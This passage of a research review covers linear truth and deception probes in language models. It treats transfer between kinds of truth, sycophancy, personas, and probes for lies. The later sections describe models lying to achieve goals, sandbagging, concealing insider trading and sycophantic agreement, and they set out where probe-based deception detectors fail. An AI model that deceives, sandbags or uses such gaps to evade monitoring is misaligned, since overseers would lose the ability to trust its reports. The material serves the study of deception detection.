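The choice of baseline can also make a result look stronger. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of statements alone, without using a language model, and tested how well they transferred between Marks and Tegmark's datasets. Classifiers trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations had an accuracy of 0.49, no better than guessing, so wording cannot explain the published probes' high accuracy on that transfer. When they were trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, their accuracy was 0.00, presumably because a pair of numbers that makes one statement true makes the other false. On that transfer, the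 published probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55, which is close to chance but far above the wording baseline, while the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, barely above the baseline.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for separate directions in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether three small models had answered correctly on seven datasets, then compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Two general-knowledge datasets had a cosine above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them. Most other pairs had a cosine below 0.5 and transferred poorly, and the directions for biology questions and mathematics problems were unlike those for the other datasets.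 A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so "orthogonal" overstates the separation between pairs near that limit.

Azizian and colleagues also trained probes under a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. For most pairs of tasks, less than 15% of the remaining weights were in the same positions. This low overlap is weaker evidence of separate representations than it seems, because when several numbers in a hidden state carry the same information, such a probe may keep any one of them.

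Their tests with mixed training data are more persuasive. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues then used labelled answers from the seventh task to find the best weighted combination of the six separate probes, but this also did worse than the seventh task's own probe. Part of the seventh task's direction must therefore be missing from every weighted combination of the other six. Replacing the linear probe with a set of 16 small neural networks did not help.

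They also tested the practical effect by requiring that a probe accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. In a fifth of the tests, an ordinary probe accepted at least 69% of the wrong answers. The most cautious way of setting the cut-off reduced the average share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

### Why the early results disagree

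Part of the disagreement is about what counts as truth. Poulis et al. distinguish studies of statements that a model reads from studies of answers that it writes. Liu et al. used responses that were chosen or written to be right or wrong, while Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. used errors that the models had made themselves. When a model doesn't recognise its own mistake, its hidden states may not mark the answer as false. A probe may then have to rely on indirect signs, such as uncertainty, which could easily differ between recalling a name and solving an equation. Poor transfer between such probes is therefore weak evidence against a general direction for falsehoods that the model can recognise.

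Difficulty may also explain why the mathematics problems differed from the rest in Azizian's results. They take several steps to solve, and Poulis and colleagues found that extra steps limit transfer even within one subject. A clearer test of generality would keep the statements simple and change only the kind of truth.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues ran such a test, comparing five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie in which honesty depends on the context as well as the facts.

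| Kind | True or honest example | False or dishonest example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Water has the formula H₂O | Water has the formula CO₂ |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information "is not wrong" | Telling a jury the correct information "is wrong" |
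| Sycophantic lying | The user favours the model's original answer, and the model repeats it | The user favours a different answer, and the model switches to it |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Told to play a dishonest person, the model says something false | Told to play a dishonest person, the model says something true |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds, and the 4,000 ethical statements came from an existing dataset. Gemini made false versions by adding "not" to some statements and changing a number or a name in others, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting negation. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that statements written by a model may still contain subtle cues.

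The sycophantic lies came from multiple-choice questions about science, mathematics and medicine, which the model answered first on their own and then after a short biography of the user. The biography might say that the user is a physics professor at Stanford who believes the answer is D. The model agrees with the user in both the honest and the dishonest examples, so a probe that only detected agreement could not tell them apart.

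The main model, Llama 3.3 70B, changed its answer to match the user's in 8.5% of cases, more often when it had been less confident. An expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may sometimes have been persuaded rather than knowingly stating a falsehood. Ying and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had given its original answer a probability above 0.5. Keeping only cases in which that answer was correct gave similar results. Either filter makes a change of mind less likely but does not rule it out.

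For each kind, they trained a logistic regression probe on hidden states from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the model's reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of its own kind. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the other four. A probe trained on definitions, for instance, scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these five probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. Probes trained on lies also failed to transfer to the five kinds of truth. The one trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitions, and the one trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on all five kinds.

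The labels in the expectation-inverted dataset are the reverse of plain truth, so a probe that tracked plain truth regardless of the instruction would score close to 0, while one that tracked whether the model was doing what the user expected would score close to 1. The probes scored 0.55, which fits neither pattern. The instruction to play a dishonest person had apparently altered the hidden states so much that the usual truth direction no longer separated true statements from false ones. The score of 0.28 suggests that some information about plain truth survived, because that probe had learned to score false statements as honest and tended to do the same on ordinary facts.

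Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the kinds of data together, including three existing tests in which models lie to achieve a goal. It did about as well on each kind as the best probe trained on a single kind. They conclude that models contain directions at every level of generality, some shared by all kinds of truth, some shared by a few, and some specific to one. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

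### What failed transfer can show

When a probe trained on one kind of data fails on another, a different probe might still work on both. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. For trivia, true statements lie at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3). For replies to a user's opinion, honest ones lie at (1, s) and dishonest ones at (−1, s), where s varies evenly between −3 and 3 for reasons unrelated to honesty. A probe trained on the trivia can rely mostly on the second number and do little better than chance on the replies, even though a probe that used only the first number would classify both correctly.

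The difference of means for trivia gives the weights (1, 3), because the second number separates the trivia statements more widely. On the replies, this probe gives honest examples a score of 1 + 3s and dishonest ones −1 + 3s. The variation in s hides most of the difference between them, so the AUROC is only about 0.6. The weights (1, 0) would classify both datasets perfectly. Logistic regression trained on both would put nearly all its weight on the first number, because a large weight on the second would misclassify some replies. So a general direction can exist even when a probe trained on trivia alone does not find it.

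Successful joint training has a similar weakness as evidence, because one probe can fit two datasets that have no feature in common. Suppose instead that trivia statements lie at (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, while replies lie at (0, 1) when honest and (0, −1) when dishonest. A probe with weights (1, 1) scores every true or honest example 1 and every false or dishonest example −1, so it classifies both datasets perfectly. But this probe is the sum of two separate probes, and it would be useless for a third kind of truth that affected only a third coordinate.

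Azizian and colleagues found something close to this second case. A probe trained on all seven tasks at once performed about as well as one made by adding the weights of the seven separate probes. They argue that if the probes' directions had overlapped much, adding them would have caused interference and lowered performance.

Researchers can distinguish a shared feature from a blend by testing the probe on a kind of data left out of its training. The results are mixed. Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets and reached 70% on new tasks, which suggests that the tasks share something. Azizian and colleagues trained on six and saw large drops. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe only on new examples of the kinds it was trained on, so its success is consistent with either a shared feature or a blend. Pairwise transfer already shows that the five kinds of truth share a good deal,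 so the remaining doubt is about the two kinds of lie.

The joint probe cannot simply be measuring whether a statement is true, because it has to score "Paris is the capital of France" as honest in an ordinary reply and as dishonest in a reply from a model told to play a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be "superpositions" (weighted sums) of specific ones. They note that their datasets do not cover every kind of truth and warn that a new form of deception could evade even a probe trained on very varied data.

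### Comparing probes by their scores

The probes that Azizian and colleagues compared may have more in common than the wide angles between them suggest. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal importance, but hidden states vary a great deal along a few dimensions and hardly at all along most. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 200 of the 8,192 available dimensions. Two probes can therefore have very different weights on dimensions that barely vary and still give nearly the same scores.

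The ordinary cosine similarity of two weight vectors, a and b, is

a · b / (√(a · a) × √(b · b))

where a · b means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. Ying and colleagues used a variant called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. If the numbers in a hidden state vary independently, aᵀΣb is the same sum as a · b, except that each product is multiplied by the variance of the corresponding number.

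Take hidden states of two independent numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is

(1 × 1 + 3 × (−3)) / (√10 × √10) = −8/10 = −0.8

so the probes appear to point in nearly opposite directions. The weighted version is

(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−3)) / (√109 × √109) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

The second figure is more informative, as two typical hidden states show. The probes score (10, 1) at 13 and 7, and (−10, 1) at −7 and −13. Their scores have the same sign both times because the first coordinate varies much more than the second.

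Across pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, measured by AUROC (R² = 0.98 in a linear fit). Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. When Ying and colleagues simulated five kinds of data, the R² for Mahalanobis similarity was at least 0.95 in every case, while for ordinary cosine it ranged from 0.01 to 0.55. Azizian and colleagues had found an R² of only 0.35 between ordinary cosine and the loss in transfer, so the angles they measured were a poor guide to what the probes shared.

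The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because aᵀΣb is the covariance of those scores. A probe whose scores closely match those of another probe that works well on the test data will also work well, so the near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks.

The measure also has limited practical use because calculating it requires a probe trained on the target data, and therefore labels for that data. Researchers can't use it to predict whether a probe will fail on questions nobody can check. Sycophancy probes and factual probes, which failed to transfer, also gave poorly matched scores by this measure.

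### Removing truth one direction at a time

If a model contained only one general truth direction, removing it should leave nothing for a new probe to find. Ying and colleagues tested this by repeatedly removing directions, starting with probes trained on all the kinds of data. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each worked well on every kind of data. The first alone ranged in accuracy from 85% on logical statements to 100% on lies about insider trading.

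They next removed directions shared by smaller groups of kinds, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, and then trained probes on one kind at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own kind, but most were near chance on the others. Bürger and colleagues had seen a smaller version of this effect when true and false statements about cities stayed separable after they removed two shared directions. The results show that information specific to one kind of truth remains after most of the shared information is removed, and that the good transfer among the five kinds had hidden this specific information.

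It is less clear whether the five general directions are five features or one feature that each probe captured imperfectly. If a probe's direction is at an angle to the feature it reads, removing that direction leaves part of the feature behind for the next probe. The forum post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that, in the setting Burns and colleagues had used, even linear probes with random weights were often quite accurate, though trained ones did better. Many different directions can therefore give good results without the model having a separate feature for each.

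In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues removed everything a linear probe could use to judge one of the five kinds of truth, then retrained probes on the others. As expected, probes for the erased kind fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. Probes for the remaining kinds were still nearly perfect on their own data, so none of them had needed the erased information. But each now transferred to some kinds and failed completely on others. Which transfers failed depended on both the kind erased and the kind used for training.

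This pattern would not arise if all kinds shared a single direction, or if each had a fully separate one. To estimate how much the kinds of truth and lie share, Ying and colleagues modelled the hidden states as a set of components, each belonging to a particular group of kinds, and looked for the simplest set that would reproduce the AUROCs before and after erasure. The largest components belonged to groups of three to six kinds, such as one shared by ethical, definitional and logical truth. The estimate assumes, as a simplification, that a probe's performance is the sum of each component's contribution. It also covers only linear probes, and the model may encode truth in ways they cannot detect.

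### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Probes trained on plain factual statements detect sycophantic lies less well in assistants than in the base models they come from. Their AUROC on these lies was 0.74 in the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the post-trained versions. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern, and the directions for facts and sycophancy were also more alike in the base models. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the difference only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights more heavily, so the finding depends partly on how one fits the probe.

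Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is correlational, so post-training could have caused the sycophancy and the change in the hidden states independently. Ying and colleagues looked only at sycophancy, and post-training may also have shifted how models represent other kinds of truth.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) reports much better transfer between sycophancy and factual truth. Pandey trained probes on prompts in which a user stated an answer to a trivia question, then tested them on true and false statements about other facts. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and 0.61 in a smaller one.

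Pandey attributes the difference from Ying's results to overfitting, arguing that a full logistic regression probe also learns details specific to its training task, while a difference of means mainly captures what the tasks share. However, the probes that transferred well were also logistic regressions on full hidden states, so overfitting cannot be the whole explanation.

A more likely explanation is that the probes were trained on different labels. Pandey trained probes to predict whether the user was wrong, using a hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had replied. This is close to predicting whether a statement in the text is true. Ying trained probes to predict whether the model had abandoned its own answer, using hidden states from across the reply. A model could represent the user's claim as false in the usual way but have a quite different signal, or no comparable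 one, for its own dishonest agreement.

Pandey also trained two models to disagree with mistaken users. The rate of sycophantic answers fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other, while the AUROC of the transferred probes changed by less than 0.03. In these two models, training against sycophancy did not separate the signal that the user is wrong from the signal for false statements.

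### Steering with general and specific directions

To test steering, Ying and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much steering changed the model's preference for the correct one. On average, steering with directions specific to one kind of data raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5%, while steering with the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

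The averages don't show that the effect of steering depended on the model's initial preference. When the model initially favoured the wrong answer, steering made almost no difference. When it was already most confident in the right one, specific directions improved the margin by about 0.10 and the general direction reduced it by about 0.11. The effective directions improved the margin mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. As Ying and colleagues acknowledge, steering changed the model's confidence but did not reliably change which answer it preferred.

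They offer two explanations for why the general direction performed poorly. The first is that it carried information about sycophancy that was irrelevant to the test. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. The second is that the probe constructs the general direction by blending specific directions, and only the specific ones affect the model's output. In that case, a general probe could still be useful for monitoring, but it would not correspond to a single signal of truth that the model uses.

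## What else a truth probe may be reading

If a general truth probe is a blend of narrower signals, some of those signals may have nothing to do with truth. True statements in a training set are often more familiar and more naturally worded than the false ones, so a probe that tracked either property would score well on similar statements. To test whether a probe tracks truth or something else, such as familiarity, researchers look for cases where the two differ, or measure how much the probe adds to predictions based on the other property alone.

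### Controls for the probe itself

A probe with thousands of weights can learn patterns that the model does not use. Researchers check for this with a control task that has meaningless labels. They might toss a coin for each city, label every sentence about that city with the result, and test the probe on new sentences about the same cities. If a probe reached 95% on truth and 90% on the coin tosses, it could be succeeding mostly by memorising cities. If it reached only 55% on the coin tosses, memorisation would be a much less likely explanation.

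Another control replaces the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. The paper recommends training the same probe on many copies of the network with random parameters. If b of the B random copies score at least as well as the trained model, then

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B)

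estimates how probable such a score would be if training had contributed nothing. With 100 random copies, none of which matches the trained model, p is about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to BERT, a small, older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies at any layer. Random layers still pass on information about the input words, so a probe can presumably pick out words like "awful" even when the layers are untrained.

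Truth probes pass this test more easily, at least for simple facts. When Bao and colleagues gave a Llama model random parameters, its truth probes did little better than guessing. The words "Paris" and "Peru" alone don't determine whether Paris is in Peru, so training must have put the relevant information into the hidden states. But that information could still be about something other than truth.

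### Plausible wording and familiar facts

Truth probes often work on negated sentences. Plausible wording cannot explain this, because false negated sentences tend to be more probable than true ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found that truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations.

Familiarity is harder to rule out. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned to associate Obama strongly with Chicago. The answer is wrong, but the model retrieves it in much the same way as a correct one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes detect this kind of retrieval rather than truth.

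They gave 12,293 incomplete factual sentences to two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong completion, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. For Llama, 1,406 errors met this condition and 7,381 did not. They then tested how well several detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

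| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Monthly Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Wikipedia page views, which involve no measurement of the model, detected unassociated errors nearly as well as hidden states did. No detector worked well on associated errors, and training the model on them also generalized poorly to new ones. After Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model to decline questions that had produced associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind, compared with 82% for the same training on unassociated errors.

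The sorting rule explains part of the contrast, because it selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. A larger problem is that the model may believe Obama was born in Chicago. A probe that tracked the model's beliefs perfectly would then score that error as true, and so would a probe for recall. To tell the two probes apart, researchers would need errors that rest on a strong association but that the model rejects when asked about them differently.

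### Confidence and difficult questions

Many probes predict whether a model's answer will be right, and they could do this by detecting hard questions. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by training probes on one model to predict whether another would answer correctly. For example, they trained a probe on Llama's hidden states to predict whether Qwen would get a question right. Llama's hidden states can show that a question is hard, but not whether Qwen remembers the answer. These probes did about as well as probes trained on the answering model's own hidden states for mathematics, and for factual questions in two of the three models.

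However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe on Llama could predict Qwen's success by predicting Llama's own. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly. On these factual questions, probes on a model's own hidden states were about 5% better than probes on the other model's, and they were better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics they still had no advantage.

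This comparison puts the borrowed probes at a disadvantage, because any sign in Llama's hidden states that Llama will succeed now leads to a wrong prediction about Qwen. But such a sign would be private information about a model's own success, so the gap is still evidence that models have such information. The amount appears to be small, since on the full test sets, most of what a correctness probe detected was available from any good model that had processed the question.

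Probes also add little to predictions made from signals in the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) predicted errors from two models' outputs, then added hidden states to the predictor. Across two tasks, this raised AUROC by 0.0016 to 0.0596. The improvements were statistically reliable, and the smallest came on a task where the output-based predictor was already close to perfect.

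*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states predict correctness better than a baseline that used features of the prompt, including the category of the question. They improved predictions by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper argues that this is expected, because correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it, whereas hidden states must encode whether to decline a question or invent an answer, since the model makes that decision.

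### The answer the model is about to give

If a probe read only the answer the model was about to give, it could never do better than the model's output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) report in *Inside-Out* that probes do much better. They measure knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and taking the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If a question has two correct answers, "NYC" and "New York City", and three incorrect ones, there are six pairs, and a method that ranks five of them correctly scores 0.83. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its hidden states beats every score computed from its output.

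The study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They scored the candidates with a linear probe and with several measures of output, including the answer's probability and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. In three small models, the probe beat the best of these measures by a relative average of 40% (a rise from 0.6 to 0.84, for example). The gap was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama.

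For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers gave a 12% relative improvement over the model's usual answer. Question difficulty cannot explain these results, since it is the same for all the candidates for a question.

The probe had an advantage over the output measures, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labelled answers to other questions about the same four relations. It could have learned, for example, what the names of record labels usually look like. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) suggests that a small amount of training is enough to give a probe this kind of advantage. Linear models fitted to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text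 output, especially for less common statistics. Some of these linear models had no labelled examples of the statistic they were estimating.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a similar gap on multiple-choice questions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they used fifty labelled questions to compute a direction from incorrect to correct answers, then chose the option that scored highest along it. On two tests of factual knowledge, this was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than choosing the option whose wording had the highest probability under the model.

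On TruthfulQA, the gain was between 38 and 52 points. A direction fitted to factual questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA. The researchers take this as a sign that models represent the two kinds of correctness separately, but the TruthfulQA direction could also reflect the wording of the correct answers in that dataset.

These comparisons may understate what the models can express. The probability of an option's wording depends partly on how common the phrase is, and Gekhman's models had to produce an answer from memory or judge one candidate at a time. A list of lettered options would let a model compare the candidates. A model may be unable to name an obscure record label unprompted but still pick it out of a list. If so, a better question would also have revealed the knowledge that the probes found.

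### Instructions and personas

A probe's scores can depend on the instructions in the prompt as well as on the facts. Probes trained on ordinary statements performed close to chance when Ying and colleagues told a model to play a dishonest person, and the truth direction rotated when Poulis and colleagues only asked whether a statement was correct. These results don't show whether the probe had stopped detecting truth or had started detecting something else, such as what a character would say.

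In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models labeled 41–89% of the falsehoods believed in 1500 as true, compared with 3–6% without the persona. Truth probe scores shifted in the same direction. The persona didn't change which statements were true, so the probes were not measuring whether the statements were true.

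When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the hidden states, the scholar persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0–13%. This is evidence against the idea that the model gave the scholar's answers because it had come to represent the scholar's beliefs as true. The scores of a second probe, placed where the model generates its answer, correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1–18% of the persona's effect. A probe's scores can evidently track a model's answers closely even if the probe isn't reading the signal that produces them.

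Ghosh is less certain about this mechanism than about the change in answers. Removing a direction also has two known weaknesses as a test. The first is that some information may remain along other directions. According to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, removing one particular direction leaves nothing for a linear classifier to use, but the method of Burns and colleagues does not find that direction. A convincing removal experiment would therefore need to show that newly trained probes fail afterwards.

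The other weakness is redundancy, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates with a minimal network. Two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Similarly, Ghosh's result shows that the models could give the scholar's answers without the directions that Ghosh removed, but they may still have used those directions when they were present.

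*When role playing do models believe what they say* separates a character's beliefs from falsehood in general by comparing two groups of statements that are false today. The groups cover the same topics, but the character would have believed the statements in the first and rejected those in the second. Since both groups are equally false, any difference between them must come from the persona. Truth probes scored the first group as less strongly false than the second, which fits the shift that Ghosh found.

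Other directions change with the persona too. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness while the model spoke as different characters. The directions differed between characters, and so did the performance of probes based on them. A probe fitted to the default assistant may therefore fail when a model adopts another persona, which may also have different preferences.

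### When a direction counts as a belief

Asking a model what it believes cannot settle the question, because its answer can depend on anything in the prompt, including the question's wording (Levinstein and Herrmann, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*). Their *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, before we call it a belief.

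The first condition is accuracy. A model's beliefs can be false, but they should usually be right on subjects where its training provided good evidence. This is the easiest condition for a probe to meet without detecting beliefs, since a probe that detects familiarity is also accurate about well-known facts.

The second is coherence, meaning that the scores for related statements should be consistent. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1 and "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" no more than 0.9. Coherence is evidence about the model only if the researchers did not train the probe to produce it. The method of Burns and colleagues selects weights that make the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so that sum is not evidence about the model.

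In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies and colleagues tested whether 21 models' verdicts on statements in three domains change when truth is defined differently. They retrained a probe on a different definition and checked whether its verdicts on the original statements changed. One new definition involved familiar statements from fiction, and another involved invented statements that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They also made similar changes in prompts and recorded how often the models no longer accepted statements they had accepted before.

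Unfamiliar statements generally caused more instability than fictional ones. When tested with prompts, models often rejected more than half of the statements they had previously accepted, and these tended to be ambiguous, technical or obscure. Training a probe on new labels changes its weights whatever the model represents, so some movement in the probes is inevitable. The difference between fictional and unfamiliar statements is more informative, because the labels changed in the same way for both. It suggests that models represent what they have read about fiction separately from fact, but have no stable representation of claims they did not see in training.

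The remaining conditions are uniformity, meaning that one way of decoding works across subjects, and use, meaning that the representation affects what the model says. The results on transfer support a moderate degree of uniformity for plain statements. The evidence for use is weaker. Steering along a truth direction changed the verdicts of Marks and Tegmark's models, but in one of them a direction for likely wording had almost as much effect. Ying's most general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers. Ghosh's personas are a further difficulty, because a representation that has little effect on what a model says about a statement would be a strange kind of belief about that statement.

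### Sentences about the probe

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues on logical grounds that no probe can be accurate about everything. Jansma adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a complete account of which of its own sentences are true. For example, a probe will mislabel the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe labels it true, the sentence is wrong about its score and is therefore false, but if the probe labels it false, the sentence is true.

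Allowing truth scores between 0 and 1 only partly solves the problem of self-referential sentences. If a sentence has score v, its negation has score 1 − v, so "This sentence is not true" can consistently have a score of 0.5. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" is still paradoxical, because a score below 0.5 would make it true and a score of 0.5 or more would make it false. Allowing only sentences whose truth varies continuously with the score avoids this, but it excludes ordinary claims that a score is above or below a threshold.

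Jansma also tried the attack on a small Qwen model, with a probe fitted to 120 labelled sentences. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 new sentences and correctly scored a self-referential sentence that isn't paradoxical, "This sentence is written in English". Its scores for the paradoxical sentences followed no clear pattern.

The argument rules out a probe that is right about every English sentence, but it applies equally to any other procedure that sorts sentences into true and false. The same kind of sentence could be written about the verdicts of a panel of human experts, for example. So the argument is not specific to hidden states or directions, despite the title. A probe could still be right about every claim in geography or medicine, or about a model's own plans, as long as the claims did not depend on the probe's output. Even the troublesome sentence is definitely true or false once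 the probe has labeled it, and a second probe, which the sentence does not mention, could label it correctly.

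## Transfer from false statements to lies and hidden goals

A lie is harder to label than a false statement. A researcher can label "Paris is in Peru" as false by checking a map, but labeling it as a lie also requires knowing what the model represents as true. Mistakes about this lead to wrong labels, which can make a probe look better or worse than it is.

### Working out what a model takes to be true

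To tell a lie from a mistake, researchers usually ask the model about the same fact when it has no reason to lie, as in the MASK benchmark. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from four open models, uses this approach for instructed lies. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), it counts a reply as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right.

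This works less well when the facts are in doubt. Another part of Liars' Bench has multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, which a model may answer wrongly to avoid helping with harm. Cooney had a second model check the answers that the benchmark marks as correct. The second model disagreed with the marked answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The second model can be wrong too, but some of the replies labelled as lies may well be honest.

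Whether a false statement made in role-play counts as a lie depends on how lying is defined. If a model playing a conspiracy theorist writes that the moon landing was staged, von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says. Cooney counts it as a lie only if the model takes the statement to be false in that context, which a model deep in a role may not do.

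Labels are least certain for models that researchers have trained to say false things. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat the sentence by reflex without representing it as false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Cooney points out that the problem is partly circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that another method can already expose.

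### Probes trained on instructed dishonesty

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, avoided part of this problem by labelling training examples according to the instruction instead of the reply. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe and build on this method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The same simple statement, such as one about blue whales, appears in the model's reply twice, once after a prompt telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to distinguish the two instructions.

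The method discards the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe might receive the hidden states for "The blue whale is the" but not for "largest" or "smallest". Since the remaining words are the same in both copies, the probe has to distinguish the copies by how the instruction changed the hidden states.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on strategic deception, in which a model deceives to achieve a goal. The scenarios included sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and concealing insider trading. The probe had been trained only on simple facts, but its AUROC on these tests was above 0.96.

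Another headline figure was too high. The probe had appeared to catch 96% of lies in a role-playing test while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies. When Cooney reproduced the work, he found that the released code set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens rather than from each reply's average score. With the cut-off corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies, though the AUROCs did not change.

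The probe also flagged innocent text, especially fiction. In one of Natarajan's examples, the model was prompted to speak for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. When it truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX, the probe scored the answer as deceptive. The probe may have been detecting a departure from the assigned role. Von Klinski's team similarly found that earlier probes often tracked compliance with instructions. On a set of well-known facts from the MASK benchmark, a probe of this kind had an AUROC of only 0.374 in the small model Gemma 2 9B.

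*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports mixed results for models trained to underperform. Similar probes produced clearly raised deception scores for one such model, Cedar, across many tests. For another, Oak, the scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when a password had restored its full ability. Cooney quotes the researchers' remark that such models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If Oak had simply learned to give weaker answers, there may have been no dishonesty for the probe to detect.

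### One kind of deception or several

Natarajan and colleagues suspected that a single contrast between honest and dishonest was too crude. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

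The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. But the method partly explains why the facts have a small effect, since each fact appears with both instructions and so can't help a probe tell them apart. They also compared only three layers, so the result doesn't show that the choice of layer rarely matters.

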